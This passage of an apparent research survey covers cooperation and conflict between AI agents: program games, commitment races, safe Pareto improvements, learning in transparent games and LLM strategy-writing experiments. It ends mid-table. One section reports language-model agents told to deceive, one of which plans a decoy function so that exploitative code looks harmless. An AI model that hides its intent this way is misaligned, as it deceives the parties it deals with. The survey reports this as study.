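Agreeing on what is fair doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* points out that many combinations of agents may satisfy the same standard. Suppose two principals agree that their agents should take turns Daring in repeated Chicken, but each builds an agent that Dares in odd-numbered rounds. The agents crash every other round, though each would do well against an agent that Dares in even-numbered rounds.

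The essay calls a related difficulty the *prior selection problem*. A prior is an agent's starting belief about something it can't observe, such as whether a threat is genuine. Standard models of games with private information assume that all players start from the same prior. Agents trained by different companies may start from different priors, because there can be many reasonable priors about another agent's intentions and little evidence to correct them.

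The essay's example is the threat described earlier, which fails because the threatener misjudges what the target believes. Let $c$ be what the target loses by giving in and $h$ what it loses if the threatener carries out the threat. A committed threatener ends up carrying out the threat when

$$p<\frac{c}{h}<\hat p,$$

where $p$ is the target's estimate of the probability that the commitment is real and $\hat p$ is what the threatener thinks that estimate is. The target then refuses, although the threatener expected it to give in. With a shared prior, $p$ and $\hat p$ are equal, so the threatener either gets its way or makes no threat. A shared prior therefore prevents the destructive outcome without making the result fair, since the target may still have to pay.

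The agents can't fix this by reporting their beliefs and taking the average, because the target can gain by reporting a lower probability than it believes. If the target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out, it refuses when the agreed probability is below 20%. A target that believes the probability is 30% could report 5%. If the threatener reports 30%, the average is 17.5%, and the target doesn't have to give in. The essay suggests that principals could instead agree in advance on a method for calculating the probability from evidence that both agents can see.

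A commenter on the essay argued that these problems arise only when agents don't know who their partner is. If the threatener could predict exactly what the target would do, it would never make a threat that would fail. This is a good reason to think recognition reduces conflict. Another commenter replied that agents may know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate.

Timing also matters, because in a program game the programs read each other only after their principals have submitted them. If one program always chooses Bach and the other always chooses Stravinsky, they will go to different concerts even if each can predict the other perfectly.

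## Can agents that still disagree avoid the cost of a fight?

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. Each is equally likely to win a war over it, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each then expects 40 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40. Because war destroys something of value, a deal that is better for both should always exist, yet states still fight. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon found essentially two explanations that don't assume irrationality. States have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer.

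Fearon also considered whether parties fight because they can't divide the prize, such as a holy site. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains that he found this less convincing, because most disputes involve several issues that the parties can trade off, and they could also draw lots for the prize.

### What readable code can fix

Readable code helps most directly with commitment. A country that is growing stronger may promise not to demand more later, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. A program can contain the promise, and the other side can check it before agreeing, provided that the code it reads is the code that will run. A program can also commit each side to accept the result of drawing lots, which settles a dispute only if the loser accepts the result.

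Private information is harder to deal with, because an agent's code shows how it decides but not necessarily whether the facts it relies on are true. Suppose country 2 would win a war 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% of the time if it is weak, and country 1 doesn't know which. With the same stakes as before, country 2 expects 60 from war if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. Country 1 makes one offer. If it offers 60, it avoids war for certain and keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when country 2 is weak, but when country 2 is strong there is a war, from which country 1 expects only 20. Country 1 does better on average with the low offer if it thinks the chance of a strong army is below 2/3, so in that case a strong country 2 fights. Country 2 can't prevent this by announcing its strength, since a weak country would announce the same thing.

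Country 2 could let in inspectors, but this may be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose defences have a weak point in one of two places. Its rival wouldn't risk a sneak attack without knowing which place was weak, but inspectors who came to assess the army would also find that out. Suppose such an attack would reduce country 2's payoff by 15. A strong country 2 that let inspectors in would receive an offer of 60 but end up with 45 after the attack, so it does better by refusing the inspection and fighting.

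DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional as well. Each player submits a program that decides, based on the other player's program, what to do and whether to reveal the player's private information. Country 2 could open its bases only if country 1's program is bound to concede 65 to a strong country 2 and never to attack the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 65 instead of 60, and country 1 gets 35 instead of 20.

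DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games of this kind. For any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it can secure, given what it knows when it submits its program, there is an equilibrium that sustains them. The programs reveal their information to one another and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different program, the others punish it and withhold their information, because the punishment may work only while that player remains uncertain. Earlier work by Françoise Forges, which didn't allow disclosure, covered only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its information. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a simulation-based version, which builds on ε-grounded FairBot and doesn't require players to use particular programs.

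This result assumes that a player can stay silent but can't disclose anything false. Agents may have an advantage over states because their willingness to fight may be visible in their code, but someone still has to inspect their armies to verify their strength. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that players may have incompatible ways of making commitments.

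### The race to commit first

Readable code can also make conflict worse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency lets agents verify cooperative commitments but also makes aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive. In Chicken, if one driver visibly commits to Dare, the other must either swerve and get 1 or crash and get −9. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, which creates a *commitment race*.

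The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either finds out, and the demands add up to 120%.

Whether it is worth racing to commit first depends on how likely a tie is. Suppose each driver in Chicken will swerve unless it has bound itself to Dare. If a driver thinks the other is binding itself at the same moment with probability $r$, its expected payoff is $5-14r$ if it binds itself and $3-2r$ if it holds back. Binding itself is better if $r$ is below 1/6. If both drivers put the risk at 10%, they will both bind themselves and crash.

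### How programs that read each other can still clash

Agents that read each other's code before acting can still clash in this way, because their principals choose the programs without seeing each other's choice. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how this can happen in the Scheduling Game. Two principals send AI assistants to arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

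| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 might expect player 2 to submit a program that chooses Slot 2 unless the other program is "always Slot 1", in which case it chooses Slot 1. Such a program makes sense for player 2 because it takes advantage of anyone who will yield and avoids a clash with anyone who won't. Player 1's best reply is "always Slot 1", which earns 3.

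Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will submit this program with probability $q$ and "always Slot 2" otherwise. Player 1 then expects $3q$ from "always Slot 1" and can get at most 1 from any other program, so it submits "always Slot 1" if $q$ is above 1/3. If player 2 has similar beliefs about player 1, it submits "always Slot 2". The assistants then choose different slots, and both principals get 0.

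Each principal has chosen the best program given its beliefs, but both have guessed wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues call it a *subjective equilibrium* when everyone does what is best given beliefs that may be mistaken. This outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either principal would have got 1 instead of 0 by giving in.

### Building in a second attempt

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each principal submit a *renegotiation program*. It contains an ordinary program, called the default, and a rule that replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. The program works as follows:

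1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default against it and take the action the default selects.
2. If it is, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Apply both programs' replacement rules to that outcome.
4. If both rules give the same improvement, play this player's part in it.
5. If they don't, take the action from step 2.

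In the Scheduling Game, the two programs' defaults could still be "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2". Each program computes that these defaults would clash. If both rules replace a clash with a meeting in Slot 3, both programs choose Slot 3 and each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

A principal might worry that being willing to renegotiate will weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming principals are certain that, if two programs don't agree on an improvement, each will treat the other's renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated the default alone. Adding renegotiation to a program then can't lower its principal's payoff, whatever the co-player submits, because the principal does at least as well as under the defaults if the programs agree on an improvement, and the same if they don't.

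The assumption excludes some ordinary programs, such as one that gives in only if the other program's text is exactly "always Slot 1". If player 1 adds renegotiation to "always Slot 1", the text no longer matches, so player 2's program insists on Slot 2 and player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. To satisfy the assumption, player 2's program would have to recognise the default inside player 1's program.

### Why each player can count on 1, but no more

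The two rules also have to give the same improvement, which can bring back the original disagreement. For example, player 1 might want to replace every clash with a meeting in Slot 1, while player 2 might want the meeting in Slot 2.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list every improvement it would accept. If the lists overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Both players have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because they can get the same results under any such rule by changing their lists. A list can also depend on the other program, so a player can accept a modest outcome from a stubborn co-player without offering it to one who would have conceded more.

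Under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, every player prefers a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each player gets at least 1 in all of these, so each can count on at least 1 instead of 0.

Starting from a clash, player 1 adds to its list every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 1. Player 2 adds every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and itself at least 1. The only outcome they both add is (1,1), so they can always fall back on it.

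The guarantee is no higher because a player who made a more generous offer could lose a better deal. Suppose player 1 also accepted (2,2), which the players could reach by tossing a coin between Slots 1 and 2. A player 2 who would have settled for (3,1) would then have a reason to remove it from its list, since it could get 2 instead of 1, and player 1's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. Accepting (1,1) doesn't create this problem, because player 2 already gets 1 from (3,1).

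More rounds of renegotiation may hardly help, even if the players have to make some progress in every round. If each player expects the other to concede nearly everything by the last round, each makes only tiny concessions while it waits, and they finish barely above (1,1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that such beliefs can keep the final payoffs arbitrarily close to the guarantee. The loss is substantial, since tossing a coin between Slots 1 and 2 would have given each player 2.

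In Chicken, the guarantee is also 1 each, compared with −9 each from a crash. Each driver would get the same 1 by giving way to the other. But the drivers can get exactly 1 each only through a lottery in which they crash one time in six, so this guarantee reduces the damage but doesn't rule out a crash.

### Changing what happens when agents fight

Renegotiation is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been in the original, however that would have gone. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would have. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country, country A would win the war 70% of the time, and fighting does 10 worth of damage to each side. War is then worth an average of 60 to A and 20 to B, while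 the lottery is worth 70 and 30. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs could simulate the war and honour the result, and mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

The countries can replace war with a lottery without agreeing on a fair division of the territory. But if they would have avoided war because it was so destructive, a less harmful lottery could tempt them to press claims they would otherwise have dropped. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how principals can avoid this by having their agents bargain as if a fight would still be as destructive as before.

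In one example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each chooses whether to raise an army or send only its leader, and whether to demand the desert.

| Demand Game | Army, demand | Army, refrain | Leader, demand | Leader, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Leader, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
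| Leader, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country leaves the decision to a commission of experts. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise one, and if both also demand the desert, there will be a war. The countries can instead instruct their commissions to send only a leader, and to treat the outcome where both demand the desert as worth −3 to each country. The commissions then face the same payoffs as they would with armies, so they should make the same choices about when to demand. But if both demand, the countries get 1 each instead of −3. Every other outcome gives the countries the same payoffs as it would with armies.

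The countries don't need to predict what their commissions will do. If each commission would demand with probability 1/4, as in the game's randomised equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions would always have avoided war, the change makes no difference.

An instruction to send only a leader must depend on the other country having given a matching instruction. If it has not, the commission raises an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals can use conditional instructions like this to implement every safe Pareto improvement as a program equilibrium, as long as the original way of playing gives each principal at least its floor.

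The argument assumes two things about the agents. First, they never choose an action when another would be better whatever the co-player does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play. Second, they make corresponding choices in games with the same structure, where each player's payoffs differ only in their scale and starting point. These assumptions are much weaker than a prediction of who will back down. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem", so they prefer methods that don't require such a prediction.

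Both assumptions can still fail. Agents might coordinate using the actions' names or precedent, which could differ between two games with identical payoffs. An agent that can make further commitments before playing might also have a use for an otherwise pointless action.

Sometimes one principal can make a safe Pareto improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose between projects and share a resource that Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 always gains by stealing, so Robot 2 wastes effort guarding the resource. Robot 1's owner can forbid it to steal and adjust its goals so that it chooses between projects as it would have before. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners do better whichever projects the robots choose.

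A *surrogate goal* uses a similar idea to make threats less harmful. An agent designs its successor to care about some new goal slightly more than about the agent's original goal. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor then does best to threaten the new goal. The successor gives in as often as it would have without the new goal, but carrying out the threat no longer harms anything the original agent cared about.

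### A token game for Chicken

Players can also make a safe Pareto improvement without changing any agent's goals. In a *token game*, the players each choose a word, such as "Dare" or "Swerve", and reveal their choices at the same time. The words have no effect by themselves, but the players have committed beforehand to act in a particular way for each combination of words.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a version of Chicken in which player 2 has a third option, Concede. Conceding gives 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 would never choose it in the ordinary game, since swerving is always better. But the total of 8 is higher than the 6 the players usually share, so both can benefit if player 1 pays player 2 to concede.

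The token game changes each payoff $v$ to $0.5v+2.5$, which moves it halfway towards 5:

| Words chosen | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players are bound to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
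| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

Suppose each driver expects to Dare while the other swerves. Neither would agree that both should swerve, because each would expect to lose 2. But both can accept the token game, since each still expects 5 and would do better than in the original game if that expectation turned out to be wrong. If the drivers play the randomised equilibrium, the token game raises each one's average payoff from about 2.67 to 3.83.

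The token game keeps the structure of Chicken, so the outcome must still be bad when both drivers say "Dare". If each driver got 4 in that case, for example, saying "Dare" would always be better than saying "Swerve", so both would say it. A driver who had expected 5 in the original game would then reject the arrangement.

In Chicken without the Concede option, payments between the drivers aren't enough, because every outcome except a crash already gives them the highest possible total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore add an outsider. The drivers commit to always swerving in reality and to making payments based on their tokens. If both say "Dare", each pays the outsider 12, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. The drivers sell the right to this 24 before they play. An outsider who expects each of them to say "Dare" one time in six would pay up to 2/3 for it. If the drivers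 split that price, their average payoffs rise from 2.67 to 3, and they never crash.

The outsider is making an ordinary bet and may lose money. The scheme also requires that the outsider can't influence the drivers and that the price doesn't change what they expect of each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the price secret until after play.

### How often improvements exist

To find out how widely these methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with between three and nine actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1. They used a computer to search for safe Pareto improvements in each game:

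| What the players can do | Games with an improvement | Games where both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on one outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Change their agents' goals and options | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| The same, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Play a token game | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| The same, with the option of destroying value | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Play a token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

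Payments make token games useful in far more cases, but most of the additional improvements benefit only one player. The other player loses nothing but has no reason of its own to agree. Both players could gain from a token game with payments in only about one game in eight.

The ability to destroy value helps in a few cases because the token game has to keep the structure of the original game. Sometimes the only way to raise one player's payoff also raises the other's, which would break that structure unless the second player destroys its gain. In two-player games where ordinary token games offer no improvement, destroying value can benefit at most one player.

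These percentages don't show how often real disputes have safe improvements, because real payoffs aren't random. The results with payments also depend on the assumption that players can transfer value without loss and never run out of money. The results are most useful for comparing the methods.

### Which improvement, and at what price?

When several improvements are available, the players may fight over which to use. Payments create more improvements but also give the players more to divide. In the random games where both players could gain, they had the same favourite improvement 97% of the time if they could change only their agents' goals and options, but 37% in token games with payments.

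Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player can benefit without winning this argument, by accepting whatever improvement the other player demands, provided that no further safe improvement is possible. In the Demand Game, even a country that gives way completely on this point avoids the war. Someone must also decide what happens if each player waits for the other to choose, but Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a lesser problem.

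The danger that players will bargain harder is more serious. A safe Pareto improvement is safe for any given pair of defaults, but principals may choose different defaults once they know it is available. In the Scheduling Game, "always Slot 1" normally risks a payoff of 0. If a clash is certain to lead to Slot 3, player 1 gets at least 1 by insisting, the most it could have got by giving in. Both principals then have good reason to insist, so a pair that would have met in Slot 1 for (3,1) might end up with (1,1).

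The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that DiGiovanni and colleagues' program with lists needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. A better program would offer the fallback only to a co-player that doesn't demand more from programs willing to renegotiate than from others. Checking this requires knowing what the co-player would have done against a different program, which is hard to establish without reading the co-player's full code.

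One possible safeguard is *participation independence*, which requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its co-player takes part in the improvement. This may not be enough, because an agent that expects most co-players to take part could demand 60% from everybody, when it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that its co-player wouldn't. Anyone who declines then faces a higher demand and a greater risk of a real fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled whether agents also need to rule this out. It also warns that an agent that hastily locks in a simple demand may leave its successors unable to join any safe improvement later.

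Most of these schemes also require commitments that both players can rely on. Token games require the players to bind themselves before they choose their tokens, and in the Chicken example player 1 must pay after player 2 has already conceded. Someone or something has to enforce that payment, as with an ordinary contract, but these schemes have the advantage that the players can sign without agreeing on what would have happened otherwise. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for safe improvements when others can verify a commitment only after the fact, but a player that breaks such a commitment must still face some consequence.

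A broken commitment can leave its victim worse off than the fight it was meant to prevent. If Aliceland keeps the bargain and sends only its leader while Bobbesia secretly raises an army, Aliceland gets −5, compared with −3 from the war.

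## Can learning systems find these cooperative equilibria?

Agents that can inspect each other may never learn to cooperate, even if cooperation is an equilibrium between them. Most learning methods make small changes to a policy and keep the ones that raise its payoff against its current co-player. A policy that cooperates only with policies like itself is the best reply to another such policy, but against most others it does no better than always defecting. Each learner therefore needs the other to learn conditional cooperation first.

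In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating pays only if it raises the probability that the co-player cooperates by more than 1/3. A learner that starts with random settings hardly responds to its co-player, so the co-player earns more by defecting. Once the co-player defects, the first learner has no reason to become more responsive. This is why the networks Todorov and colleagues started off unresponsive didn't reliably learn to cooperate.

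### Learners that simulate each other

Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied two learners that could predict each other's moves. They played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma again and again, with ten times the payoffs used here, and adjusted their policies after each game. Each policy consisted of four probabilities:

- how often it simulates its co-player before acting
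- how often it cooperates when it acts without simulating
- how often it cooperates after a simulated co-player cooperates
- how often it cooperates after a simulated co-player defects

A policy had to act without simulating in at least one game in a thousand, so that the simulations would end. The learners could therefore have learned ε-grounded FairBot, which nearly always simulates its co-player and copies the result.

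Ordinary learners, which treat the co-player as a fixed part of their environment, always ended up defecting. They started with all four probabilities near 1/2, so each cooperated about half the time whatever it predicted, and neither could gain by cooperating.

Hutter then started the learners close to ε-grounded FairBot, with the first three probabilities at about 95% and the last at about 5%. If one learner's probability of cooperating rose by 10 percentage points, the other's rose by about 8.6 points. That ratio, about 0.86, is far above the one third needed, and the learners cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred adjustments.

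Learners drift away from ε-grounded FairBot because copying makes small errors spread. Suppose the co-player follows ε-grounded FairBot 99% of the time and acts at random otherwise, with ε at 0.001. With the payoffs used in this report's examples, a program that always cooperates averages about 2.99 against this co-player. ε-grounded FairBot averages about 2.16, because the two programs copy any random defection in their long chains of simulations, and each ends up cooperating 58% of the time. Each learner therefore does better by moving towards unconditional cooperation. But this removes its co-player's reason to cooperate, and both drift towards defection.

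### Anticipating how the other will learn

A learner can avoid this by considering how its own policy affects what its co-player learns next. Hutter tested two such methods. One was *learning with opponent-learning awareness*, or LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA learner predicts its co-player's next adjustment and shifts its own policy to make that adjustment more favourable to itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives it a reason to keep rewarding cooperation, since doing so teaches the co-player to cooperate.

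Two LOLA learners that started at random averaged about 29 out of a possible 30 after 1,000 adjustments. They did not become exact copies of ε-grounded FairBot. In each pair, the learner that earned slightly more tended to defect when it acted without simulating. The other learner acted without simulating more often than ε-grounded FairBot would, and sometimes cooperated even after a simulated defection.

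Chicken was much harder. In Hutter's version, two drivers who both swerve get 30 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 30. When two ordinary learners played, one ended up always going straight and the other always swerving. A LOLA learner could push its co-player into swerving. A learner that overestimated its co-player's learning speed threefold averaged 33, while a co-player that assumed the true speed averaged about 10.

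If both learners try this in Chicken, they may crash. With a simplified version of the method and a high enough assumed learning speed, each learner expected that going straight would make the other swerve, so both kept going straight. Hutter also considers principals who choose learning agents to play for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their choice is easy, because agents that anticipate each other's learning nearly always cooperate. In Chicken, the principals still face the original conflict over who yields.

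### Training against copies first

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports a different solution for neural networks that see only a noisy score of how different they are. To prevent the networks from finding cooperation by chance, the researchers used a high-dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma in which each network produces a mathematical function instead of choosing between two actions. The closer this function is to one target, the more the network cooperates, and the closer it is to another, the more it defects. Each network gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −6.

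The two networks took turns learning, each adjusting to do better against the other's current version. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.26.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately on two easier tasks:

1. **Play against a copy of itself.** The difference score is zero and the copy does whatever the network does, so the network gets −1 by cooperating and −5 by defecting. It learns to cooperate.
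2. **Play against a randomly generated network.** A random network doesn't reward cooperation, so the trained network learns to defect when the difference is large.

Pretraining took about 30 seconds per network on a laptop, while training a pair together took about three hours. All the pretrained networks cooperated at low difference scores and moved towards defection as the score rose. After training against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs still cooperated partially. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. Results varied a lot, and the worst-off player in the successful runs got −4.85, barely better than mutual defection.

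The pairs cooperated almost fully when they first met, but they quickly lost some of this cooperation. Pretraining had given the networks roughly the right kind of policy, but the pairs were not yet in equilibrium. When the researchers made small random changes to a network at this stage, close to half of the changes raised its payoff. The paper suggests that the networks hadn't learned to make fine enough distinctions. A network that can tell a copy of itself from a random network may still cooperate with a trained one that defects slightly more than it does. Its co-player can then defect a little more without losing much.

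The partial cooperation that remained was much more stable. In all but one of the successful runs, none of 10,000 small random changes to either network raised its payoff. This is good evidence that the networks had reached an equilibrium with respect to small changes, but a very different policy might still exploit them.

The researchers also tried LOLA without pretraining. They tested 128 combinations of settings and retested the most promising ones. The best combination ended in partial cooperation in 12 of 20 further runs, and in many of those the payoffs were still fluctuating. Pretraining was more reliable, but it may not carry over to other games, because in many games the best reply to a random opponent does badly against a competent one.

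### Letting language models write the programs

A language model doesn't have to discover conditional cooperation from a random start, because its training data includes descriptions of strategies such as tit for tat. It can also write its strategy as a short program that another model can read, which avoids having to feed one large neural network into another.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a co-player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings. So the model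 was mostly following the logic of the code, not just recognising familiar words.

However, the test doesn't cover the distinction that matters most for cooperation. Tit for tat and a program that always cooperates both count as cooperative, because both cooperate with a cooperator, even though only tit for tat punishes defection.

The researchers then had pairs of agents, all running on the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten programs in turn. Before writing each one after the first, it saw its co-player's previous program and the results so far. While playing, each program could also read the other's current code. The agents played two games:

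- **A ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma.** Each round paid 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defected.
- **The Coin Game.** Two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. Any coin is worth 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. Players cooperate by taking only their own colour.

Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive the other agent where this would help. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. In a second language model's classification of the programs, deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with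 any frequency.

One deceptive agent worked out that its opponent in the Coin Game always followed a simple greedy rule. It planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next move and include a decoy function to make the code look harmless. The finished program predicted the move but had no decoy.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

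### Do the programs depend on each other's code?

These agents could read their co-players' code, but that may not be why they cooperated. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used the other's code and found that the first versions relied on it most and later versions much less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves and don't need to read code. The agents still adapted to each other, but mostly by rewriting their programs between matches.

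In a separate, more direct test of similarity, two agents running on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The programs then played a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

This shows that programs don't need identical text to cooperate, but it isn't good evidence that they recognised each other's strategies. The instructions suggested crude tests, such as counting how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appeared in the other program or checking its length. They also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat if the code was unclear. Two programs that followed only this last advice would cooperate in every round without recognising anything. The experiment didn't include a program that contained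 the right words but defected anyway, so it can't show that the method is robust.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used o4-mini to improve programs step by step. The model reads the co-player's program and writes a program in response, which the researchers run to find errors and measure its payoff. An automated method turns the results into written feedback and revises the model's instructions. After several attempts, the process switches to improving the other player's program.

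They tested this on three games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the hardest game, the best combination of actions gives each player 11, but some mismatches give each player −30. The programs quickly found the best outcome in all three games. They did less well in a game where two agents must move around a grid and pick up food together. Performance there was unstable and fell in later steps, so the method returned the best pair of programs it had found at any step.

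These games don't test whether learners can overcome the temptation to defect. Neither player can gain at the other's expense, so the exploitation rate is necessarily zero, and the best outcome is already a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The model uses the co-player's code to write its program, but the finished programs don't read each other's code. The model's program wouldn't respond if the co-player then submitted a different program, so it gives the co-player no new reason to cooperate.

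### Strategies in plain language

If a language model has to interpret the code anyway, principals could submit a description of their strategy instead. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tests this. Glass notes that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's source code, analysing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

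In Glass's game, one player has 60 units and can share them equally or keep them all. Each player's strategy is a short text. A language model reads both texts and determines what the first player's strategy would do. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Each extra unit adds less to a player's payoff than the one before, so when the first player shares, the recipient gains about five times as much as the giver loses.

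Glass compared nine strategies, with Claude Opus 4.6 making the decisions. Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored highest at 59.1. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes scored 40.4. When two Mirrors meet, their rule allows both to share or both to take, as with two FairBots. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots will cooperate, but the Mirrors shared only because the model happened to choose the cooperative reading.

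The models mostly agreed about what the texts meant. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did in 78. The disagreements were all about borderline judgements, such as whether a strategy was too generous to defectors. Such misreadings can still matter, because a cooperative strategy loses far more when others mistakenly refuse to share with it than when it mistakenly shares with them. None of the nine strategies pretended to be cooperative to exploit the others, and the tournament rules banned secret handshakes, so these results only show that the models agree about honest descriptions.

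Glass also modelled a population in which successful strategies become more common. When all nine strategies started in equal numbers, conditional cooperators took over. But seven of the nine were conditional, so they only had to spread. Likewise, the populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated already contained cooperative programs. Universal taking is still an equilibrium in Glass's game, because no strategy can do better than always taking against players who always take.

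Two conditionally cooperative strategies can still clash. One of Glass's strategies, Cooperation coalition, refuses to share with anyone who is generous to defectors, including those who share with everybody. Another, Chivalry, refuses to share with anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Both share with ordinary cooperators and punish defectors, but they take from each other.

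## What do language models do when told the other player is like them?

Language models can also play these games directly, choosing a move instead of writing a program or a strategy. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect when the prompt gives no information about the co-player. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the six models averaged only 0.072 in one-shot dilemmas, where 1 would mean universal cooperation. When the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common, GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out and the average fell to 0.021.

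One more sentence in the prompt, about how similar the co-player is, changes this completely for some models and not at all for others.

### A similarity score from 0% to 100%

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the co-player's probability of cooperating by more than 1/2.

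The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points. They also gave it a score for how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, and said the other agent could see the score too. They raised the score from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and asked each model ten times at every step.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
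|---|---|
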